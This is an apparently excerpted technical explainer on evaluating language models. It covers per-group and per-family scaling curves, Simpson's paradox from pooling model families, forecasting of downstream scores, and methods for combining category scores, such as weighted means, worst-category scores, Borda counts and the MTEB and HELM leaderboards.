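A category table usually compares two models. Researchers with results for models of many sizes can instead fit a scaling curve to each part of the data and see where scores rise, fall or stay flat. "Per-family" scaling curves can mean one curve for each group of tasks or one for each model family.

Separate curves for task groups can reveal masking, while those for model families can reveal a Simpson's paradox, in which the pooled trend is opposite to the trend within every family.

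### Opposite curves for easy and hard questions

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) splits MMLU by difficulty to try to explain emergent abilities, where performance hardly changes with scale up to some threshold and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo took results from 56 language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, ranked the questions by how well the smaller models did on them, and divided the ranking into ten groups of about 1,404 questions each.

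Accuracy is a coarse measure for small models, because many of them score close to the 25% that guessing would give. Wu and Lo therefore used a continuous measure, the target-conditioned (TC) Brier score, which depends only on the probability p that the model gives to the right option. The penalty for each question is

(1 − p)²

A model that gives the right option a probability of 25% has a penalty of 0.56. If the probability rises to 40%, the penalty falls to 0.36, even if the model still gives a wrong option a higher probability. The score can therefore improve before accuracy does.

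As models became larger, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered in a U shape. Performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. Among the smaller models, these changes roughly cancelled out, so the aggregate score stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on easy questions began to rise again.

Whether the trends cancel depends on the benchmark's mix of questions. If performance rises by 4 points on easy questions and falls by 4 on hard ones, the total stays flat only if the two groups are the same size. If 70% of the questions were easy, the total would rise by 1.6 points. The scale at which a benchmark's total starts to rise sharply therefore depends on its mix of questions as well as on what the models can do.

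### How sorting can create opposite curves

Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the answers of the same small models whose trend they then plotted, which can produce opposite curves by itself. If ten small models guess at random on a large set of four-choice questions, each scores about 25%. If a researcher then sorts the questions by how many models got them right, the models will average about 50% on the "easiest" tenth and about 4% on the "hardest" tenth. A larger model that also guesses would score about 25% on both. Performance would seem to halve on the easy questions and rise steeply on the hard ones, while the total stayed flat.

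A similar effect can occur among the small models themselves. The performance gap between easy and hard questions is widest for the models whose answers most resemble the average answers used for sorting. If the medium-sized models in the group resembled that average more than the smallest and largest did, performance would rise and then fall with model size on the easy questions, and fall and then rise on the hard ones, even if all the models were equally good.

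Real models agree with each other much more than random guessers do, so chance probably explains less of the pattern in Wu and Lo's data. Chance also cannot explain the steady rise on easy questions in large models, because the sorting effect pushes those scores down. As with Hakim's 115 problems, a cleaner test would sort the questions using one set of models and plot the scores of another.

The choice of score may also contribute to opposite trends. A small model that spreads its probability almost evenly over four options has a penalty of about 0.56 on every question. If a somewhat larger model puts nearly all its probability on one option, its average penalty is close to its error rate. It then scores better than the small model on groups where it is right more than about 44% of the time, and worse on the others. Greater confidence could therefore improve scores on easy questions and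 worsen them on hard ones, even if the two models preferred the same options.

In Wu and Lo's checks, the pattern was weaker with other metrics, as expected under this explanation. It was absent on ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores on both rise fairly steadily even among small models, so neither has a long flat stretch that opposite curves could account for. The pattern's absence there also suggests that sorting by difficulty does not always create it.

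### Forecasting with Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo used their finding to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the threshold, where the total is still flat, and divides the questions into an easier and a harder group. It fits a polynomial to each group's TC Brier score and extends both curves to larger models. It then averages the two curves to forecast the score for the whole benchmark and converts that forecast into accuracy. A plain average is correct only because the groups are the same size.

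Wu and Lo report that fitting separate curves can forecast both the threshold at which the total starts to rise and the performance beyond it. While the total is still flat, a single curve fitted to it gives little sign of a coming rise, but the separate curves may already be bending.

Wu and Lo chose the degree of each polynomial to suit the shape they expected. A quadratic has one turning point, so it can fit a U. Performance that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, so it needs at least a cubic. Both curves can only rise after their last turning point. The data still determine when the forecast rises and how steeply, but the choice of shapes makes an eventual rise very likely. The curves also have no upper limit, so they predict impossible scores if extended far enough.

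The forecasts were also retrospective. Wu and Lo already had results for the larger models, so they knew roughly where the threshold was when they chose which models to fit. A developer with only small models would see a flat total and not know whether a threshold was coming. Wu and Lo's own checks show that the forecast depends on both the degrees and the cutoff.

### Grouping questions that improve in the same way

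The closest follow-up is *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), by Xu, Chen and colleagues at the technology company ByteDance. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters, using the same architecture and data mix. The eight smaller models answered each benchmark question 100 times, which gave each question a list of eight pass rates. The researchers then clustered questions with similar lists, so each cluster contains questions on which performance changes with model size in a similar way, whereas Wu and Lo grouped questions by average difficulty.

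For most questions, the pass rate rose steadily with model size. This differs from Wu and Lo's curves, perhaps because Xu and colleagues kept the training recipe constant, although they also used different benchmarks and a different measure.

They fitted this curve to each cluster:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC⁻ᵇ − c)

Here C is training compute, g is the accuracy from guessing, a and b determine how accuracy rises, and c determines its ceiling. The researchers set aside clusters where accuracy did not rise reliably and forecast accuracy on the rest. They then used a smooth curve to convert that forecast into a score for the full benchmark.

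For the 70-billion-parameter model, the cluster-based forecasts were off by an average of 1.55 percentage points over eight benchmarks, compared with 3.10 for a single exponential curve per benchmark. They were more accurate on six of the eight. The improvement depended on the quality of the clusters. When the researchers replaced their clustering algorithm with standard k-means, the average error was 3.06 points, about the same as with a single curve.

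The advantage was less clear for a mixture-of-experts model. The average error was 3.11 points for the clusters and 3.95 for the single curve, but the single curve was more accurate on four of the seven benchmarks. The clusters had the lower average only because of AGIEval, where their error was 0.57 points and the single curve's was 7.79.

This method is designed to forecast total scores and is poorly suited to finding declines, because it would exclude any group of questions on which larger models got worse. The clusters it kept covered 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro but only 53% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. The final conversion also assumes that the full score rises whenever the score on the kept questions does.

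### Are averages easier to predict than single tasks?

Separate curves are useful for forecasting only if the separate results are predictable. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They used the smaller models to predict the largest model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and then its error rate on benchmarks:

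error rate = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and the researchers estimated ε, k and γ from the data. The forecasts for single tasks were far less accurate than those for the average of 17 tasks:

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
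| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

(The figures show how far each forecast missed, as a percentage of the true error rate.)

Averages are easier to predict partly because forecasts that are too high offset ones that are too low. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and about equally large, the error in the average would be about a quarter of the error on a single task. The table shows a much larger gap between the two, so luck may have helped too. When Gadre and colleagues left one model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the error for the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

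Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one small model had scored 10 points or more above guessing on each. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

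The 39% figure is specific to one set of experiments, not a fixed property of the tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another study that used some of the same training text and tasks. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved smoothly in the other study. On BoolQ, the trend was visible in the first set of results but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

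Even the measure on the horizontal axis can change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy on CoQA, a question-answering task, against loss. Models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when they measured loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on code.

Some single tasks are easier to predict than averages. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models with up to about 1 billion parameters to forecast the scores of one with 13 billion. With the benchmarks' usual metrics, the forecast missed by 2.3% for the average of 30 tasks, but by only 0.4% for SocialIQA and 0.5% for PIQA. The forecast for the average of six mathematics tasks missed by 46.0%, more than for GSM8K (38.6%) or Minerva MATH (11.9%), the only two of the six with separately listed results. Averaging does not reduce the error much when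 most of the forecasts miss in the same direction.

A continuous metric like the one Wu and Lo used often made forecasts more accurate, but not always. When Heineman and colleagues measured how low a probability the model gave the correct answer, the forecast error fell to 5.0% for the mathematics average and 0.4% for the average of all 30 tasks. For SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

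Heineman and colleagues also found that MMLU had a higher signal-to-noise ratio with 16 of its 57 subjects than with all of them. The other subjects are not necessarily faulty. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, 10 were also among the 20 noisiest, but chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven. Dropping noisy subjects could also remove a subject in which larger models do worse.

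*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on learning in real-world environments, proves that the average of many tasks' S-shaped curves approaches a single S-shaped curve if, among other conditions, the tasks have similar midpoints and improve at similar speeds. A benchmark on which some tasks improve early and others late may not meet these conditions.

Curves can also fit an average well but its parts poorly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits curves to results on five benchmarks during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The average was smoother than some of the separate results, so the paper cautions that the fit to the average does not show that each benchmark is predictable. A straight line and a curve that levels off both fitted the early results well, but the better predictor of later results varied between training runs and benchmarks.

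More flexible methods can improve forecasts for individual tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted to each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future losses.

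The new method predicted some tasks much better than others. Its average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, where predicting the average accuracy from the training data would have missed by 7.0. The logistic curves also transferred poorly between model families, with errors about four times as large on new families as on new runs of the models used to fit them.

### Pooling two model families

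Pooling families can reverse a trend as well as make forecasts less accurate. Take an older family with models of 1 and 10 billion parameters, and a newer one with models of 30 and 300 billion. All four answer the same benchmark, and a researcher fits one straight line to their scores against the logarithm of size:

| Family | Parameters | Score | Score on the pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 billion | 60% | 57.9% |
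| Older | 10 billion | 55% | 65.7% |
| Newer | 30 billion | 80% | 69.3% |
| Newer | 300 billion | 75% | 77.1% |

In both families, the score falls by 5 points for each tenfold increase in size. A line fitted to both families together rises by about 7.7 points per tenfold increase because the newer models are both larger and better.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between them. The newer family's average score is 20 points higher, and its models are 30 times as large, which is about 1.48 tenfold steps. The slope between families is therefore 20/1.48, or about 13.5. The weights are the shares of the variation in log size that lie within families (31.4%) and between them (68.6%):

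0.314 × (−5) + 0.686 × 13.5 ≈ 7.7

For a model with 3 trillion parameters in the newer family, the pooled line predicts a score of about 85%, while the family's own trend predicts 70%. The pooled line is a fair description of these four models, since the larger ones tend to score higher, but it does not show what would happen if the developer made a model larger and changed nothing else.

Alipourfard and colleagues propose checking for such reversals by comparing the sign of the pooled slope with the average sign of the slopes within groups. In this example, the pooled slope is positive and both family slopes are negative, so the check flags a reversal. Because the check uses only signs, a family that improves by 0.1 points counts as much as one that declines by 10.

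In real data, newer families also differ from older ones in ways other than size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training on test tasks can make performance look more predictable and mix the effect of compute with that of time. If newer models are larger and have also trained more on tasks like those in the test, gains from that training look like gains from size in a pooled curve.

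### What a few models can show

Fitting a separate line for each family avoids this problem, but each line is often fitted to very little data. A straight line always fits two models exactly, so the fit can't show whether a line is the right shape. Among the vision-language families that Saxena and colleagues studied, Molmo 2 had two models and Gemma 3 had three. In most of the declines they found, accuracy also rose and fell as models grew, so a straight line would have been a poor summary.

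Accuracy that falls with each increase in size across three or more models is better evidence than a single drop. Saxena and colleagues point to Qwen's own report on Qwen3-VL, in which accuracy on CountBench falls from 88.4% to 84.9% to 80.5% across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even then, size may not be the cause, because the training recipe may have changed too.

The scores are also uncertain. If each of the four models in the pooling example had answered 500 questions, and their results were independent, the five-point decline would have a 95% margin of error of 6.1 points in the older family and 5.2 in the newer one, so neither decline would be statistically significant alone. If both families share one true slope, the combined estimate is a five-point decline with a margin of 4.0 points, which is significant. If a category had only 50 questions, the separate margins would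 be about 19 and 16 points and the combined margin about 13, so even the combined estimate would not be significant.

Asking more questions does not remove the noise from training. Across the last 30 saved versions of training runs with 1-billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on ARC-Challenge vary over a range of 1.7 points. A small dip in a model family's curve may therefore depend on which version the developer released. Averaging scores over several late versions can reduce this noise, but outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes those versions.

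Poor tuning can distort the small end of a scaling curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters using many combinations of training settings, such as learning rates. With only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not see a reliable relation between size and loss. With 64, the relation was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

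Small models were much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes a small model badly and a large one well, the family's curve looks steeper than it should and may not show a real decline with size. These models are far smaller than most commercial ones, so the problem mainly affects curves that start from very small experiments.

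*Sloth* (2024) proposes a compromise between one pooled curve and a separate curve for every family. It assumes that a few underlying skills explain scores on many benchmarks, and that model size and training data affect those skills similarly in every family. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill, and the method can estimate this efficiency from a single model per family.

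In the pooling example, a simple version of this idea would give each family its own starting level but the same slope:

score = family level + slope × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

The best fit has a slope of −5, with levels of 60 for the older family and about 87.4 for the newer one. It therefore shows the decline that appeared as a rise in the pooled line.

The shared slope can also give wrong predictions for a family that differs from the rest. If nine families improve with size and a tenth gets worse, a method fitted with only one model from the tenth will predict that the tenth improves too. Detecting the decline requires at least two sizes from that family and enough items to distinguish the difference from chance.

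## Choosing the weights when one score is needed

A table of category scores often doesn't settle which model is better, because each model leads in some categories. A company choosing between models, or a developer deciding whether to release a new one, must then weigh the categories against each other. A single score with published weights lets others see that judgement and dispute it.

A single score is also usually less noisy than separate category scores because it draws on all the items. It is harder to quote selectively if the developer fixed the weights before seeing any results.

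### The same results under six methods

The table below applies six methods to the earlier benchmark with 950 majority items and 50 minority items. Four of them are weighted means and differ only in the weights w_g. The geometric mean and the worst-category score combine the category scores in other ways. Here n_g is the number of items in category g, N the total number of items, k the number of categories, q_g the share of real requests that fall in category g, and c_g the harm done by one failure there:

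| Method | Formula | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item shares | w_g = n_g/N | 79.5% | 81.8% ± 2.4 |
| Expected use | w_g = q_g | 79.0% | 79.6% ± 2.5 |
| Severity of harm | w_g = q_g × c_g / Σ (q_h × c_h) | 77.5% | 73.0% ± 3.8 |
| Equal weights | w_g = 1/k | 75.0% | 62.0% ± 6.9 |
| Geometric mean | S = (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_k)^(1/k) | 74.8% | 58.0% ± 9.9 |
| Worst category | S = the lowest s_g | 70.0% | 40.0% ± 13.6 |

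(The expected-use row assumes that 10% of real requests are of the minority kind. The severity row also assumes that a failure on one of them does three times as much harm.)

The weighted mean falls whenever the minority category has more than about 11.8% of the weight. The methods that show the decline most clearly also have the widest margins of error, because they give the most weight to the 50 minority items.

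**Item shares** give the least noisy total here, but the weights then depend on which items the builders chose, and a developer can raise the total most by improving the largest categories. Builders can limit the imbalance by capping the number of items per category. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard for Arabic from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses at most 1,000 random items from each subset for this reason. In the example, a cap of 200 items would raise the minority's weight to 20% and lower the total from 78.0% to 75.2%.

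**Equal weights** turn a rise of 2.3 points into a fall of 13. However, the 50 minority items then make up half the score, so each counts as much as 19 majority items, and the margin of error on the new model's score almost triples. The benchmark would need roughly 530 minority items to bring that margin back to 2.4 points. The fall of 13 points is still significant, with a margin of error of 7.6 points, but noise could easily hide a smaller decline or create the appearance of one.

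Small categories are also easy to exploit. One more right answer in the minority category adds a full point to the equally weighted score, so a developer could raise that score quickly by training on similar items. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which analyses this kind of training, gives each task its own measure of how hard it is to manipulate, because tasks differ in size, complexity and the compute needed to train on them.

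The effect of equal weights also depends on how the builders draw the categories. If they divided the 950 majority items into nine subjects with the same scores, the minority category would have a weight of 10%, and the new model's score would rise by 0.6 points.

Weighting by **expected use** suits a buyer who wants to know how often a model will give a good answer, although different buyers need different weights. These weights hide rare but serious failures. A developer can also choose a description of typical use that favours its own model.

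**Severity weights** correct for rare, serious failures, but someone has to decide how much worse one harm is than another. In the example, the score would rise if both kinds of failure were equally harmful, but fall if a minority failure did more than 1.2 times as much harm as a majority one. Developers who set the ratio after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the score rises or falls. Published ratios can be much larger. *First, do NOHARM*, for example, uses a ratio of 24 to 1 between severe and mild harms.

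**The geometric mean** depends on ratios. If the score in one of two categories halves, the other score must double to make up for it. This penalises very low scores, and a zero in any category makes the whole result zero. One lucky answer in a category with almost no right answers can also raise the result a lot.

Near the top of the scale, however, the geometric mean can hide more than an ordinary average. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 99% of requests in one category and 50% in another, and its successor scores 90% and 55%. The geometric mean is 70.4% for both models, even though unsafe answers in the first category rose from 1% to 10%. The ordinary average falls from 74.5% to 72.5%.

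**The worst-category score** does not let a strong category make up for a weak one, so it suits tests where any serious weakness is unacceptable. It depends heavily on chance when there are many categories. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 57 subjects, with 100 items per subject, its lowest subject score would typically be about 70%. Adding more subjects would lower the result further, even if the model were just as good at them. A benchmark builder could raise the score by merging a weak category with a stronger one, and a model developer could raise it by working only on the weakest category.

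### Ranks and win rates

Another approach uses only the order of the models in each category. Let m be the number of models, and b_ig the number of other models that model i beats in category g. The win rate of model i is

W_i = Σ b_ig / (k × (m − 1))

The sum before the division is the Borda count, which some elections use. If there are no ties or missing results, a model's rank within a category is m − b_ig, so the win rate, the Borda count and the mean rank put the models in the same order.

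Ranks avoid a problem with averaging scores on different scales. If models differ by 40 points on one task and by 2 on another, the first task largely decides how their averages compare. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes ranking models with voting rules instead of the usual mean, which it calls "utilitarian" after the moral theory that adds up everyone's welfare.

However, ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. In the 950/50 example, the new model scores 4 points higher in the majority category and 30 points lower in the minority category, so both models have a win rate of 50%. A decline doesn't change a model's win rate unless it takes the model below a competitor.

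Win rates also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, which a fourth model, D, then joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before D | Order after D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
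| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and tie for first place. Afterwards B has 19 wins out of 27 and A has 16, although the order of A, B and C is unchanged on every task. (The paper gives A 17 wins, but its rankings add up to 16.) D ranks below B on all nine tasks and above A on three, so adding D helps B more. A developer with several models could exploit this by submitting an extra one that a rival's model often fails to beat.

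### MTEB and HELM change in opposite directions

Two well-known leaderboards have changed how they combine scores. One is MTEB, which compares text-embedding models. Search engines and similar software use these models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Zhang and Hardt list MTEB's earlier version, which had 56 tasks, among the benchmarks that rank models by average score.

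*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expands the benchmark to more than 500 tasks and uses 132 of them for its main multilingual ranking. It reports a mean over all tasks and a mean over task categories, but ranks the models by Borda count because earlier work had found that method more robust for comparing language-processing systems.

*What are the best systems?* (2022) reports that rankings based on a Kemeny consensus were more reliable than rankings by mean score. A Kemeny consensus is the ranking that disagrees as little as possible with the rankings on the individual tasks. It is very hard to compute for many models, but the Borda count approximates it very well, according to *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022).

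The mean over tasks and the mean over categories give tasks different weights. Of the 132 tasks, 43 are classification tasks and only 5 are multilabel classification, in which a text can have several labels. Multilabel classification has 3.8% of the weight in the mean over tasks and 12.5% in the mean over the eight categories. If a model scored ten points lower on multilabel classification, its mean over tasks would fall by 0.4 points and its mean over categories by 1.25. Even so, both means rank the 12 models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested in the same order.

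The Borda count changed the order of three models:

| Model | Mean over tasks | Mean over categories | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-small | 55.5 (6th) | 55.2 (6th) | 784 (7th) |
| LaBSE | 52.1 (7th) | 51.9 (7th) | 719 (8th) |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 52.0 (8th) | 51.1 (8th) | 830 (6th) |

Multilingual-mpnet-base has the highest score of the 12 models on pair classification (judging how two texts are related), but it is 28 points behind the leader on bitext mining (matching sentences with their translations). Its mean scores reflect the full 28-point gap, while its Borda count depends only on how many models are ahead of it on each task. If a new version lost another ten points on tasks where the old one was already last, its Borda count would not change.

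HELM Classic and HELM Lite, the early general leaderboards in Stanford's HELM collection, ranked models by mean win rate. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM launched HELM Capabilities, which instead uses the mean score over five tests, after rescaling one test's scores from 1–10 to 0–1.

Stanford CRFM gives two reasons for the change. A win rate depends on which models are compared, as the example with model D illustrates. It is also sensitive to tiny score differences that reverse ranks. If three models score 80.0%, 80.1% and 80.2% on one of five tests, a gain of 0.3 points moves the last model to first place on that test and raises its overall win rate by 20 points, but raises its mean score by only 0.06 points.

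Under the new method, a high score on one test can decide the ranking, which rank-based methods try to avoid. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of a high score on the mathematics test Omni-MATH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674, although it had the best score on two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Two more models led on the remaining two tests. With five equally weighted tests, a 2.5-point advantage on one of them is enough to produce the gap between first and second place, and a win rate might well have put Claude first.

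HELM is no longer under active development. It entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Why diverse benchmarks have unstable rankings

Each leaderboard gave up one weakness for another. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains part of the difficulty. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They show that no method based only on ranks can meet all of these conditions:

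- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models are present.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

Win rates meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because they use the size of each difference, but averages need scores that are comparable between tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tries to avoid the theorem's result by relaxing the last condition. It examines when the models can be put in a single order such that each metric's ranking peaks at one point in that order and falls with distance from it on either side. When rankings fit this pattern, majority votes between pairs of models can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C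 beats A.

Arrow's theorem does not show how unstable real rankings are, so Zhang and Hardt measured this on 18 benchmarks. Seven average scores, and 11 use win rates. For each one they calculated diversity, or how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

D = 1 − 12 × Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (n² × (m³ − m))

n is the number of tasks, R_i is the sum of model i's ranks over all tasks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. D is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

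For the benchmarks that average scores, they then measured how far the ranking could move if some of the answer keys became random. If a share α_j of the answers in task j keeps its original labels, model i's expected score on the task changes from s_ij to

α_j × s_ij + (1 − α_j) × p_j

where p_j is the score on the randomly relabelled part. This keeps the models in the same order on the task but shrinks the gaps between them. Since p_j is the same for every model, the new overall ranking is simply the ranking by a weighted mean with weights proportional to α_j. Zhang and Hardt's algorithm therefore searches for the weights that disturb the ranking most:

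| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 9 of 27 possible places |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 62 of 86 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 85 of 99 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM combines common sense, mathematics and science. Across all the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped and at 0.77 with the largest move. Zhang and Hardt also plotted artificial benchmarks, such as one that repeats a single task and one with random scores. If the correlations include these extremes, they probably exaggerate how closely diversity is related to swaps and moves in real benchmarks. GLUE, for instance, is almost as uniform as SuperGLUE, but one of its models could move much further than any in SuperGLUE.

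These are worst cases, because the search could reduce a task's weight to 1% of another's or less, which no sensible builder would do. MMTEB's two means differ by ordinary amounts in how they weight tasks, and they ranked its 12 models in the same order, although those models were also far apart in quality. But even when no task could have less than half the weight of another, 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs swapped order, and one model moved 45 places.

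For the benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added the weaker models that changed this ranking most. Diversity and instability were less closely related here, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the possible distance. That distance can be only two places, because seven of the 11 benchmarks have just 26 models, which puts five in the top fifth.

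The trade-off also applies when comparing old and new versions of a model. The weights affect the direction of the total only when some categories improve and others decline, which is also when masking can occur. A builder could avoid the problem by keeping only categories that rise and fall together, but the benchmark could not then detect a decline in a skill that changes separately.

### Declines that every method can miss

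Any weighted mean with positive weights can hide a loss in one category, because a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for it. Raising that category's weight only increases the gain needed to offset the loss. A loss is certain to lower the total only if the other categories have too little room to improve. In the 950/50 example with equal weights, the majority category started at 80%, so it could gain at most 20 points. Any minority loss of more than 20 points would lower the score, but a smaller one could still be hidden. Giving one category all the weight would expose every loss in that category, but the score would then ignore the others.

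A worst-category score does not solve this, because it depends only on whichever category is lowest. If a model's worst category stays at 70%, another can fall from 95% to 71% without changing the score. Between OpenAI's o1 and o3, the lowest category score in the test of difficult harmful requests fell from 0.85 to 0.82. That fall shows that something got worse, but it understates the nine-point drop on hateful threats, because o1's lowest score was in a different category, self-harm instructions. Between the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, every category except extremism improved. Extremism was never the lowest category, so the worst-category score must have risen and would not have shown the small decline on extremism.
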